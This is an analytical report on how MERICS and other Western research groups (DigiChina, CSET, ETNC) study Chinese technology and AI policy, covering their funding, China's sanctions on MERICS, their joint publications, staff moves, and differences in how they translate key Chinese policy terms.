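# MERICS and other Western analysts of Chinese technology policy: DigiChina, CSET and the European Think-tank Network on China

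## Who the organisations are and whom they serve

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China and advises European governments and companies about it. One of its main fields is Chinese technology policy, and lately artificial intelligence (AI). It is one of a fairly small set of Western groups that study this field using Chinese-language documents. The DigiChina Project at Stanford University translates Chinese technology policy and publishes commentary on it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, does policy research for American officials. The European Think-tank Network on China (ETNC) links one institute from each of 24 countries, with MERICS representing Germany.

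The language matters because China's leaders announce much of their policy in set phrases. A typical occasion is the Politburo study session, where the top leaders hear an expert on one subject and Xi Jinping speaks. Usually the state publishes only a summary. MERICS's July 2025 report *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* recounts that Xi called for an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) system of hardware and software at the April 2025 session on AI. The phrase means technology free of any foreign dependence that others could use against China, and translators render it in different ways. Another set phrase, the "whole-of-nation system" (举国体制), means concentrating the resources of state and society on chosen technologies.

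Export controls limit what companies may sell abroad. The ones discussed here are mostly American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. "De-risking" is the EU's policy of reducing dangerous dependence on China without cutting ties altogether. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, proposed it in March 2023.

### MERICS

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in 2013 and is still its only shareholder. Grotewold and Piduhn, who run the foundation, say the Schmidt family, merchants from Duisburg, established it in 1996. The foundation has its headquarters in Essen and an office in Beijing. It was also MERICS's sole funder until 2018. From 2019 MERICS had to find co-funding, according to its *Advisory board* page.

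Stiftung Mercator supplied 66 percent of MERICS's €3.48 million budget in 2023, according to MERICS. In 2024 the budget grew to €3.96 million and the foundation's share fell to 52.6 percent, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. The foundation's contribution therefore fell from roughly €2.3 million to €2.1 million, and the growth came from other sources. The foundation has promised €12 million for 2024 to 2028.

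Much of the new money is public. In 2024 the German government decided to give MERICS €500,000 a year in core funding, which is not tied to a particular project. France and Japan support its research under what it calls a strategic partnership, and the European Commission and two British ministries have paid for projects or publications. Another 56 organisations, 32 public and 24 private, pay for membership and get privileged access to the institute's expertise. Their fees came to about €240,000 in 2024, or 6 percent of the budget, so membership gives no company much financial leverage over the institute.

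In the German Bundestag's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), MERICS declared about €2.14 million from Stiftung Mercator and €470,000 in core funding from the German Foreign Office for 2025. The German research ministry gave between €160,000 and €170,000 for three projects, one of them on how China turns civilian research to military use. Britain's foreign ministry gave somewhat less, partly for a project described only as internal and confidential. MERICS also declared that its staff brief the Chancellery, ministries and members of parliament, carry out commissioned research for ministries, and occasionally write expert opinions for parliamentary hearings. It declared no attempt to influence any specific law.

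MERICS states on its *Governance* page that it keeps sole editorial control, refuses money from funders who seek to steer its findings, prefers European funders and takes nothing from "anti-democratic" actors. These are the institute's own assurances of independence, and its ties to the German state are close. Its advisory board, which gives strategic advice and does not edit reports, includes the head of the Foreign Office's Asia-Pacific division, a representative of business, and Marietje Schaake of the Cyber Policy Center at Stanford, the university that hosts DigiChina.

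MERICS has about 20 full-time researchers and an office in Brussels, and describes itself as the largest European institute that works only on contemporary China. Its *Experts* page lists forty people, but half of them are fellows of various kinds. These people cover many subjects besides technology. MERICS lists fourteen research fields in a guide to its website written for large language models, from the Communist Party and Hong Kong to climate policy and China's relations with Russia. It publishes long reports, short comments, briefs, newsletters and podcasts.

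MERICS's most concentrated technology work is the China Tech Observatory, a three-year project it launched on 26 September 2024 with around €460,000 from the German research ministry (MERICS, 2024). The observatory follows AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum technology, green technologies and digital connectivity. Antonia Hmaidi, who works on chips and operating systems, leads it. Rebecca Arcesati covers AI regulation, and the computer scientist Wendy Chang covers AI capabilities. The team publishes graphics, short analyses and a newsletter on an open English-language site. It also planned workshops for natural and social scientists and a yearly conference for people who do data-driven research on China, because information from inside the country has become harder to get.

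Bettina Stark-Watzinger, the research minister at the time, called China "a competitor and systemic rival" in science and wanted the observatory to help German universities judge the risks of working with Chinese partners. MERICS described the observatory a little more openly, as a basis for deciding where cooperation "still makes sense". Both descriptions suggest that it first serves German or European institutions with such decisions to make. The project is small, with about €150,000 a year, or about 4 percent of the institute's 2024 budget, spread over six technologies.

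### DigiChina and CSET

DigiChina began as a loose group of scholars and analysts hosted by New America, a think tank in Washington, and published its first work in July 2017. The founders included Graham Webster, then a fellow at New America, and Rogier Creemers, a China specialist at Leiden University in the Netherlands, so the project had a European side from the start. That year it also published the first complete English translation of China's national AI plan, which set out the country's ambitions up to 2030.

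Money followed the translation. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a joint fund of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab, gave $250,000. When New America announced the grant, DigiChina had published work by 12 scholars from 10 organisations, which says something about how it operates: it is closer to an edited journal than to an institute with departments. (Tim Hwang, who ran the fund, later co-wrote a CSET paper on decoupling from China. The field is not large.)

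Webster took the project to Stanford in 2019 and is still its editor-in-chief, according to *Graham Webster*, his profile page at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The project's major funding now comes from the Ford Foundation. DigiChina says its purpose is to understand Chinese technology policy "through direct engagement with primary sources". To that end, it publishes translations, explanations of context, and forums in which several invited specialists comment briefly on one Chinese policy event.

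CSET opened at Georgetown in 2019, funded largely by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. It covers emerging technology and security in general, but a very large part of its work is on China. *CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem* (Daniels, 2023) is the best short account of that work. The brief condenses twenty CSET papers, on subjects from chipmaking equipment to the links between Chinese universities and state hackers.

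Daniels says three things set the center apart. It has its own translation pipeline, which by then had produced more than 500 translations of Chinese policy documents. It uses machine learning on Chinese-language data, and in one case found AI companies that two leading commercial databases had missed. It also employs technical specialists in fields such as semiconductors, cybersecurity and patents. MERICS has people with some of these skills, but half a dozen people who divide six technologies among them cannot work this way on all six.

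### A network without researchers of its own

ETNC has no research staff. Two institutes, Elcano in Madrid and the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri) in Paris, launched it at a meeting in Brussels on 6 November 2014, with experts from eleven EU countries. MERICS then helped them get the project going. According to Ifri's *European Think-tank Network on China (ETNC)* page, members resolved to meet every six months, each time in a different capital, and the participating institutes cover the costs themselves, with no outside funder. MERICS hosted the meetings in November 2015 and November 2022.

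The members debate possible topics and choose one. Researchers then write chapters on their own countries, and the network publishes them as a report. The edition on Europe between the United States and China, for example, has 22 national chapters and one on the EU. Earlier subjects include Chinese investment, soft power, dependence and de-risking, and the latest report covers China as a technology power. Norway and Britain, which are outside the EU, also take part.

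Authors alone are responsible for what they sign, and neither the network nor their institutes endorse it, so ETNC has no position on China in the way that a single institute might. MERICS supplies the German view, on equal terms with an institute in Riga or Sofia that may have only a few people working on China. The network is useful for comparing European capitals' approaches to China, and its readers are mostly the people who have to reconcile them.

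### Whom they write for

All four organisations say they want to improve understanding of China, but they differ on whom they want to inform and how those readers are supposed to use what they learn.

CSET is the most direct about whom it serves. Daniels writes that knowing what China is doing "will allow U.S. officials to favorably shape technological and strategic competition with China". The brief ends with advice to Washington on subjects as different as chip equipment and green cards. Allies appear mainly as partners in an American effort.

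In its AI report, MERICS tells European policymakers that they need to follow China's progress "for example to predict US export controls that might affect European companies". It adds that they may also learn where Europe has leverage and what could go wrong with a "EuroStack", a proposed European set of chips, software and AI models that would depend less on foreign suppliers. An analyst in Washington can read the same Chinese document about chips as one in Berlin, but write for readers who may help to draft the next export control rather than have to predict it.

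DigiChina names no government as its client. When it was still at New America, the think tank's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, tied the project to a mission "to renew America", but Webster and the funders spoke of an international readership and a worldwide debate on AI ethics that had to include China. This probably makes DigiChina the easiest of the American groups for a European to work with, since contributors do not have to endorse anyone's competition strategy.

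### The Chinese sanctions

MERICS also differs from the two American groups because the Chinese government has targeted it directly. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on Chinese officials and one entity over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) replied the same day with a list of ten people and four entities that it accused of harming China's interests and spreading "lies and disinformation". Most were politicians or EU bodies, and MERICS was the only research institute.

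The ministry barred the listed individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. It also restricted them, and "companies and institutions associated with them", from doing business with China. None of the ten was listed as a MERICS researcher, so the entry ban, as written, did not name the institute's staff. The business restriction was vague but plainly applied to MERICS, and the institute's partners could not tell how broadly "associated" would be interpreted. In a short statement, MERICS regretted the decision, rejected the allegations and said it would keep looking for opportunities for dialogue.

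Academics elsewhere saw the sanctions as an attack on the whole field. Several hundred of them signed a *Solidarity statement on behalf of scholars sanctioned for their work on China*. It also defended Björn Jerdén of the Swedish National China Centre, Adrian Zenz, and Jo Smith Finley of Newcastle University, whom China had put on a separate British list. The signatories called on Beijing to revoke the sanctions, asked their own universities to be open about agreements with institutions in autocratic states, and warned against "decoupling, which would benefit nobody".

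The signatories included researchers at the French, Latvian, Slovak and Swedish institutes that now represent their countries in ETNC. Jerdén's centre is part of the Swedish member. The American signatories included Andrew Nathan of Columbia University and Orville Schell of the Asia Society. They signed as individuals, so their signatures are evidence of sympathy between scholars, not of an alliance between institutes.

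China has since slowly loosened the sanctions. It seems to have made a first attempt in November 2021, when a former Chinese ambassador reportedly met MERICS representatives. Lo relied on unnamed sources for this in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*, and neither side confirmed it. The visit coincided with news that the EU would renew its own sanctions, and it produced no result. In April 2025 China lifted its measures against sitting members of the European Parliament but kept MERICS on the list (Table.Media, *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions*, 2025). In July 2025 it at least partly eased the measures against the institute, whose director, Mikko Huotari, could travel to China again. It is not clear whether China has also lifted the restriction on business.

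That helps explain why, in December 2025, *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (di Carlo, 2025) listed MERICS in the core group of an EU-funded think-tank exchange with China. The Chinese side includes the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Fudan University and the China Institute of International Studies, the think tank of the ministry that had announced the sanctions. All six European institutes that contributed to the volume belong to ETNC.

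The way the exchange is organised also helps. The European Policy Centre in Brussels coordinates it with two of the European institutes and the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, so MERICS may never have needed its own contract with a Chinese body, which a restriction on business would most obviously cover. Chinese and European authors write separately on each theme, with very little editing, so the two sides do not have to agree on a text. On AI, the Beijing center contributed a paper about national security and cross-border data, and Arcesati of MERICS wrote one about how far the EU and China could cooperate on governing the most advanced models.

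## Joint reports, invited contributions and staff moves

Most of MERICS's work with other Western analysts resembles its exchange with Chinese institutes, in that the authors write separately and publish under one cover. Joint publications therefore show that two institutes can plan and finish a project together, but they are much weaker evidence that the institutes think alike. A guest comment, a conference talk or a past job is weaker evidence still.

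### The European network

MERICS's strongest documented tie is to ETNC, which it coordinates with Ifri and Elcano. Two MERICS staff members, Bernhard Bartsch and Claudia Wessling, edited ETNC's twelfth report, *Fragmented Europe* (2026), which covers how European countries deal with China as a power in technology and innovation.

Every author had to explain how their country responds to China as a technology power and how it manages the mixture of cooperation, competition and rivalry. The full question is on MERICS's web page for the report. Each author also covered recent trends in collaboration, the most important fields, changes in policy and the outlook. Twelve peer reviewers from within the network read the drafts. All twelve also wrote for the report, which lists none of them under MERICS.

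The result has 22 country chapters and one on the EU. (MERICS and Clingendael, the Dutch member, both give the number of country chapters as 24 on their websites. Probably somebody counted members. The network has 24 institutes, but the ones in Bulgaria, Greece and Norway have no chapter this time, and Ireland has a chapter but no member institute.)

Only four of the 34 authors worked at MERICS, the same number as at Clingendael. But the MERICS authors wrote the executive summary and the chapters on the EU and Germany, and MERICS also credits its analyst Alexander Davey with the chapter on Ireland. Although each author in the network answers only for their own chapter, writing the summary gives MERICS real influence over how the 22 country studies are understood, since many readers will read no further.

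In the summary, Wessling and Bartsch (2026) find that most EU governments now take the risks of depending on Chinese technology seriously, and that they agree much less on what to do about it. Companies and universities mostly follow their own plans. The authors sort the 22 countries into four groups:

- France, Germany, Italy and Britain are among the countries that China's rise affects most.
- Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden are also heavily exposed, but handle the risk in very different ways.
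- Hungary, Ireland, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain put cooperation first.
- Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Slovenia have more limited dealings with China in technology.

The grouping is somewhat inconsistent, because it sorts some countries by how exposed they are and others by what they want. Lithuania, whose position Wessling and Bartsch call one of the most alarmist in Europe, is grouped with Romania, where they find no debate about the risks. The details about individual countries are more useful. For example, Chinese firms supply much of Denmark's electric bus fleet, while the Danish government restricts Chinese 5G equipment, drones and surveillance technology. Czech security agencies warn against Chinese 5G and solar technology, but Czech investment in both continues.

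Rebecca Arcesati, who now heads MERICS's science, technology and innovation programme, wrote the EU chapter. In *EU* (2026), she examines three products that Europe buys from China: older types of chips, electric car batteries, and solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid.

In October 2025 the Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it suspected the chief executive of improperly transferring assets. China responded by blocking shipments of packaged chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia had been sending 70 to 80 percent of its wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, to China for processing, testing and packaging. European car companies had not prepared for this, and some had to cut or stop production.

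China has around 30 percent of the world's capacity to make these older chips, not counting testing and packaging. Arcesati also cites a projected European shortfall of 12.7 million wafers a year by 2030, with planned factories covering less than half of it. That projection comes from a 2023 position paper by the German car industry's association, whose members have an interest in more chip plants being built. Chinese producers make 65 percent of the world's batteries. More than 80 percent of inverters come from China, and because they need remote access for updates, Arcesati treats them as a security problem as well as an economic one.

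She is fairly pessimistic about the remedies. Brussels and some national governments would like Chinese battery makers to hand over technology in return for access to European sites and customers, but China requires export licences for several of these technologies and extended the requirement to more in July 2025. Other remedies are expensive at a time when governments are also paying for defence, or depend on companies that still want Chinese technology. She writes that the United States, once a partner in de-risking, "is now undermining the EU". She thinks this will change what it costs European governments to act on the risks from China, but not how they judge those risks.

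The German chapter, also by Wessling and Bartsch, is gloomier. It describes an "existential crisis" in which German industry lost around 120,000 jobs in 2025. That year German exports to China fell by 9.7 percent, and imports from China rose by 8.8 percent. Chinese machinery makers delivered €48.7 billion of goods to the EU, up from €20 billion in 2018. German exports of car parts to China fell from €9.7 billion in 2021 to €6.7 billion in 2025, while imports grew from €1.3 billion to €2.3 billion. Germany also imported €324 million worth of whole cars from China in April 2026, up from €35 million in April 2025, though these figures cover only single months. Wessling and Bartsch concede that nobody has reliable figures on how many of the lost jobs are due to Chinese competition.

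Many Germans who work with China draw the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In a survey by the German Chamber of Commerce in China, 68 percent of German firms favoured joint research and development with Chinese partners, though the chamber presumably hears little from firms that have stayed out of China. In a Max Planck Society survey, 55 percent of respondents called scientific collaboration with China important or essential to their research. Wessling and Bartsch state in the heading of their outlook that the risks are greater than the opportunities, but they are more cautious in the text. They describe one future in which Chinese companies hollow out German industry and another in which a G7-led bloc pushes Chinese technology to the margins, and they do not choose between them.

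MERICS had a smaller part in ETNC's *Dependence in Europe's Relations with China* (2022), which covered 18 countries and the EU. Ifri led the editing. MERICS was one of four institutes that helped with editorial review, and Bartsch, Barbara Pongratz and Vincent Brussee wrote the report's chapter on Germany. The editors left "dependence" undefined to learn how people in each country understood and discussed it. Only about a quarter of the countries had both a serious public debate about dependence and a concerted government effort to deal with it.

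The German authors concluded then that, in the words of MERICS's summary, "mutual interdependence is closer to reality" than one-sided dependence on China. Four years later, the title of the German chapter presents "mutual benefit" as something Germany has lost. Bartsch is an author of both chapters, so a change of staff can't fully explain the difference. Some of it arises because the first report was about debates and the second about technology. The rest is probably a real change in Germany's situation and in how MERICS sees it.

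Ifri led in 2022 and MERICS in 2026. MERICS's move from reviewer to editor may only reflect whose turn it was, and doesn't show that it has taken over the network. Membership also seems to depend partly on individuals. Britain's member was Chatham House in 2022 and is now the Lau China Institute at King's College London, and Tim Summers was an author both times, under a different institute each time.

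### Two American partners

MERICS co-writes most closely with Rhodium Group, an American research firm. Each spring the two publish a report on Chinese foreign direct investment in Europe, meaning the businesses that Chinese companies buy or build there. In the latest edition, *Chinese Investment Rises to 7-Year High* (Kratz, Mischer and colleagues, 2026), people from both organisations put their names to one text and one set of numbers, which ETNC authors never have to do.

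Chinese investment in the EU and Britain rose by 67 percent in 2025, to €16.8 billion, according to *Chinese Investment in Europe Rises to Seven-Year High*, by Rhodium Group and MERICS. New factories and other projects built from scratch accounted for a record €8.9 billion of that, and takeovers for the other €7.9 billion. Europe received nearly a quarter of all Chinese direct investment abroad, up from 17 percent the year before.

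Rhodium calls its partnership with MERICS "long-standing". The two work closely together, but only on Chinese companies' investment, and Rhodium supplied three of the four authors in 2026. Agreeing on how much those companies invested in the previous year doesn't commit either organisation to a view on export controls. ETNC still looks like the stronger tie, because MERICS helps to run it and works through it with institutes in 23 other countries on a different topic each time.

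MERICS has worked on technology policy with the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a research institute of the University of California. They held a two-day conference in Berlin in September 2023. The programme, IGCC and MERICS's *Conference on the Chinese National Innovation and Techno-Industrial Eco-Systems* (2023), starts from the observation that the Chinese government increasingly tries to manage every stage from basic research to finished products in industry and defence. Researchers had mostly studied these stages separately, and the organisers wanted to look at them together.

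Barry Naughton, an economist of China at the University of California San Diego, was to speak on large state research missions. Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS was to cover the whole-of-nation system, Arcesati AI, and Antonia Hmaidi research funding and policy documents. The programme also lists Liu Xielin, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state university in Beijing, as a discussant. The event was scheduled for MERICS's offices, two and a half years after China sanctioned the institute. The programme shows only who agreed to come, and some of those listed may have dropped out.

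The conference papers became a MERICS and IGCC series of policy briefs, *Re-engineering China's innovation machine*. Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, asked whether China's socialist system gives it an edge in science and technology. Naughton, in *Re-engineering the Innovation Chain*, described how the ambition and cost of Chinese industrial policy have grown since 2020.

The series also includes a MERICS brief, *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, which describes three Chinese responses to American export controls. The government is linking data centres and supercomputers into a national network so that developers can get more out of the chips they have. State laboratories such as Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen bring companies and universities together to train large models. Chinese researchers and firms are also looking for partners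 outside the United States, especially in Europe. This may not work well, according to the brief, because officials have to persuade competing companies to share scarce resources, and local governments may build computing centres that nobody needs.

As with ETNC, the partners, a Berlin think tank and an American university institute, agreed on the questions and shared the branding, while individual authors wrote the answers. In 2017 and 2018 Mikko Huotari, MERICS's director, was a guest scholar at the University of California San Diego, where Naughton and IGCC's director, Tai Ming Cheung, both teach. The partnership may have grown out of that stay, but nothing in the programme confirms this.

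### Guests in DigiChina's Forums

MERICS's tie to DigiChina is much looser. In July 2026 DigiChina asked Arcesati and four other specialists to comment on Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the announcements around it. It published their comments in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. The other four, none of them from CSET, were Samm Sacks of New America and Johns Hopkins University, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group and Johanna Costigan of DigiChina.

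DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, from April 2025, has eight contributors, including Helen Toner of CSET but nobody from MERICS. Toner and DigiChina's co-founder Rogier Creemers both wrote for DigiChina's April 2023 Forum on China's draft rules for generative AI, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*

Arcesati appeared under her MERICS title, so readers could reasonably take her as speaking from the institute. But a Forum entry is a few hundred words under one person's name, and the editors can choose a new group for each event. An invitation shows that the editors know someone's work and think it worth printing, but the lack of one means very little, especially when the pool is this small. Toner, Costigan and the analyst Paul Triolo each appear in two of these three Forums, and Costigan and Triolo had changed employers in between.

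Two web searches for other MERICS contributors to DigiChina since 2017 found nobody. The searches were far from a full check of DigiChina's archive, and nine years of articles could easily include one or two more. But they make a regular arrangement between the two organisations unlikely, because one of them would probably have mentioned it on its website.

### No joint report with CSET

MERICS and CSET seem never to have published a report together. Three web searches found none, though they could have missed something, such as a journal article by one person from each organization. A formal partnership would be hard to overlook, because think tanks advertise their joint reports, as MERICS does with Rhodium and IGCC.

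MERICS and CSET have shared at least two events. In the MERICS web seminar *China as an AI superpower?* (video dated 1 July 2020), Lorand Laskai discussed how to measure China's progress in AI with Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University and Hans Uszkoreit of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. Laskai was then a visiting researcher at CSET and a law student at Yale, so he represented CSET only loosely. The programme for the 2023 Berlin conference listed a talk by Emily Weinstein of CSET on China's state key laboratories. IGCC co-organised the conference and may well have invited her.

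MERICS uses CSET's published data, which doesn't require a partnership. For example, MERICS (2023) drew on CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, among other sources, for its map of Chinese-European collaboration in AI.

MERICS and CSET may have no joint report because CSET has its own translators, data specialists and readers in Washington, and so has less need of a partner. This is a guess, and neither organisation seems to have explained the matter publicly. The reason can't be a general reluctance at MERICS to work with Americans, since it has worked with Rhodium and IGCC, and the lack of a joint report isn't evidence of a quarrel.

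### People who changed jobs

Caroline Meinhardt is the clearest personal link between MERICS and DigiChina. According to her DigiChina profile, she spent five years in Beijing and Berlin as a consultant and analyst at the consultancy APCO Worldwide and at MERICS, where she worked on Chinese technology and industrial policy. She then went to Stanford for a master's degree, though neither MERICS nor DigiChina sent her. She was a student editor at DigiChina in spring 2022 and wrote for its Forum on generative AI a year later.

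Gregor Sebastian's move from MERICS to Rhodium differs in that the partnership between the two probably came first and may have made the move easier. He was on the Berlin programme as a MERICS analyst in September 2023. By May 2025 he was at Rhodium and had co-written that year's investment report, *Chinese Investment Rebounds Despite Growing Frictions* (Kratz, Zenglein and colleagues, 2025), with two people from MERICS. Aurelio Insisa joined MERICS from the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome, Italy's member of ETNC. The 2026 report still lists him under his old institute, but MERICS counts his chapter on Italy among its own contributions.

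Consultancies appear in these careers at least as often as think tanks. The biographies in the Berlin programme show that Alexander Brown of MERICS and Jimmy Goodrich of the American Semiconductor Industry Association had both worked for APCO. Groenewegen-Lau and Rhodium's Camille Boullenois had both worked for China Policy, a research and advisory company in Beijing. Boullenois had then run the Brussels office of another consultancy, Sinolytics, where Michael Laha went after a fellowship at MERICS. People with shared backgrounds like these can call each other, and have probably learned to read Chinese policy documents in similar ways, even if their employers have no relationship.

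Vincent Brussee, a co-author of the 2022 German chapter, is now an associate fellow at MERICS and a doctoral candidate at Leiden, according to MERICS's *The challenge of obtaining information from China, with Vincent Brussee*. Creemers teaches at the same university, but that alone doesn't establish a link between MERICS and DigiChina.

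## Whose translations and data each group relies on

DigiChina and CSET share translations. When one quotes the other's English version of a speech, it also adopts the other's choice of words and any mistakes. MERICS mostly works from the Chinese originals and relies on CSET mainly for data.

### One summary, several translations

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo heard Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lecture on AI, and Xi spoke afterwards. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a summary in Chinese the next day. By 28 April Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, had translated it in full as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He included the Chinese characters for some phrases and linked to an archived copy of the original. In two notes he explained what a study session is and pointed out that the Politburo had held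 only one earlier session on AI, in October 2018, with a link to an English translation of that session's summary.

That older text is DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), published while the project was at New America. Its editor said DigiChina produced it because state media had covered the session in much less detail in English than in Chinese.

Within days of Murphy's translation, Webster organized DigiChina's Forum on the 2025 session around it. He warned readers that some contributors had translated the quoted phrases themselves, and he tried to footnote the substantive differences. DigiChina didn't retranslate the 2025 summary, just as CSET hadn't retranslated the 2018 one. Nothing suggests a formal agreement, but each group seems to trust the other's work enough not to repeat it.

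The groups do not always share translations. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, made its own translation of the 2025 summary. MERICS discussed the session in its July 2025 AI report and cited the Chinese text on the government's website, although Murphy's version had been online for about two months. In the MERICS report Xi calls for "self-reliance and self-strengthening", where Murphy's translation has "self-reliant". Xinhua's own English account, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), uses the same phrase as MERICS, but the phrase is such a common translation of 自立自强 that the match is little evidence that MERICS took it from Xinhua.

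### What the choice of words changes

The table compares three terms. The MERICS versions come from the July 2025 report, Groenewegen-Lau's brief on whole-of-nation innovation, and *Embodied AI*, a robotics report by Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026).

| Chinese | CSET | DigiChina | MERICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 自主可控 | autonomously controllable | independent (or indigenous) and controllable | independent and controllable |
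| 新型举国体制 | new structure for leveraging national capabilities | no version of its own in the 2025 Forum; one contributor has "new whole-of-nation" approach | new-style whole-of-nation effort |
| 安全 | safe, safety | secure (2018); safe or secure, depending on context (2025) | safe |

Murphy's "autonomously controllable" follows the Chinese closely. But in his translation it describes an AI "software and hardware system", so an English reader could easily imagine a system that runs itself. Webster prevents this misreading with a footnote about foreign dependence. DigiChina's two options also differ in a way that might matter to a European company. "Indigenous" excludes foreign suppliers, while "independent" may allow a supplier whom Washington can't order to stop selling.

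Murphy's translation of 新型举国体制 sounds like an administrative reform, while "whole-of-nation" sounds like a war effort. CSIS's "new national system" conveys almost nothing. Xinhua's "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide" is probably the clearest. Usage varies even within CSET, whose analyst Hanna Dohmen wrote of China's "whole-of-nation approach" in evidence to a US congressional commission, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2025). That label can also mislead without explanation. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, uses it in DigiChina's Forum but explains that the approach relies on the market to deliver technical breakthroughs, which few readers would guess from the label.

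The choice between "safe" and "secure" probably matters most. Chinese has one word, 安全, for both. In English, "AI safety" suggests accidents and systems that escape human control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and national defence. In DigiChina's 2018 translation, Xi wants AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable", and in Murphy's 2025 translation he wants to ensure its "safety, reliability, and controllability". The Chinese phrase is the same both times, but anyone who followed the link in Murphy's note and compared the English texts might conclude that Xi had changed his mind about what was dangerous. Xi did say more about risk in 2025, but this phrase is not evidence of that. Webster flagged the problem in a footnote and added that translations of the term are "rarely perfect".

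The Chinese government's translators are no more consistent. They translated 安全 in several ways in the official bilingual text of Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). In one paragraph, AI should be "secure and controllable". Later the old trio of adjectives returns as "safe, secure and controllable", without "reliable". In another sentence, the Chinese gives development and 安全 equal weight, but the English mentions only China's "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". That makes Xi sound slightly more cautious in English than in Chinese.

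The speech also contained the phrase 内生和衍生风险, which analysts soon noticed. The official English translation, "inherent and secondary risks", also appears in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Arcesati and Xiaomeng Lu both used this translation, alongside the Chinese, in DigiChina's Forum on the speech. Literally, 内生 means arising from within and 衍生 means derived from something else. "Secondary" can suggest that the derived risks are less important, which the Chinese does not imply.

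The Chinese government published the full speech in both Chinese and English, so nobody had to wait for Murphy to translate it. This is convenient for foreign analysts, but it also lets Beijing choose the English words they use to discuss the speaker.

### Ninety endnotes

MERICS's July 2025 report has 90 endnotes, 24 of which cite archived copies of Chinese-language pages. The first eleven cover the Politburo session, the 2017 national AI plan and the start of the chapter on chips, and none cites another group's translation. For the 2017 plan, the report cites the Chinese original and a European Parliament briefing. DigiChina had published a complete English translation of the plan, but none of the 90 notes mentions DigiChina.

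Only five of the 24 notes link to government websites. Most of the others link to the Chinese business and technology press, WeChat accounts or a site that ranks language models. One links to a thread where programmers discuss which site they use to store their code. CSET and DigiChina mostly translate policy documents, so the MERICS team probably had no existing translation to use for much of what it was reading.

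CSET appears in four notes. Note 13 cites a study of Huawei's AI chips by Jacob Feldgoise and Dohmen to support the point that design changes in the 910B chip suggest limits in Chinese manufacturing. Notes 73 to 75, in a passage on Chinese AI research, cite the Country Activity Tracker, an online CSET data tool, and a CSET article on how to measure research output. According to that passage, China accounted for roughly 40 percent of highly cited AI papers in 2021 and had overtaken the American share in 2016. A considerable proportion of its highly cited work came from collaboration with Americans, but papers written without them explain much of China's gain on the United States.

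MERICS gives no second source for these figures, so if CSET's method overcounts or undercounts Chinese papers, the MERICS passage does too. This is the clearest case of one group depending on the other, and a small team would need a long time to collect these numbers itself.

The authors also cite CSIS in three notes, and RAND, Rhodium, IGCC and the newsletter ChinaTalk in two each. CSET is therefore the most cited American research organisation, but only by a small margin. The authors cite Reuters in six notes.

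Of the first 60 notes to *Embodied AI*, 34 cite Chinese-language sources, about twice the share in the 2025 report. The subject probably explains most of the difference, since it required company announcements, city subsidy plans and the new five-year plan. *Embodied AI* also uses other groups' translations. It cites DigiChina's version of the 2017 AI plan twice and, for a Chinese view of AI and employment, CSIS's translation of an article by the economist Cai Fang. It cites CSET once, for a report on embodied AI as a path to artificial general intelligence.

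Wendy Chang and Arcesati worked on both reports. Both cite the same plan, one in Chinese and the other, a year later, in DigiChina's English translation. MERICS evidently has no rule against borrowing translations, and its analysts seem to use whichever version is convenient.

### Citations in the other direction

Dohmen's February 2025 testimony has 44 footnotes. One cites a MERICS brief by Alexander Brown and Andreas Mischer to support her point that the aims of the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" still guide Chinese policy, although public discussion of the plan has faded since 2018. Three footnotes cite CSET's translations of Chinese documents, and a dozen cite a single CSET report that Dohmen co-wrote on the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

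Five months later MERICS cited Dohmen's work on Huawei, so people in the two organisations do read each other, though one testimony isn't enough to tell how often. Dohmen was also speaking to an American commission about her own research, and it would have been odd for her to cite mostly Europeans.

The MERICS report illustrates several other weaknesses of counts like these. Notes 67 and 82 cite briefs by Groenewegen-Lau and Arcesati, both of MERICS, from a series that MERICS and IGCC organised together. Because the notes credit IGCC, they look like borrowing from an American institute. Note 12 credits MERICS for Antonia Hmaidi's study of Huawei, which MERICS and IGCC list in the same series. Arcesati and Hmaidi co-wrote the 2025 report, so two of these three notes are self-citations. Note 36 cites a MERICS report that Arcesati wrote with Caroline Meinhardt, who later went to DigiChina, and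 a count by organisation would miss that connection.

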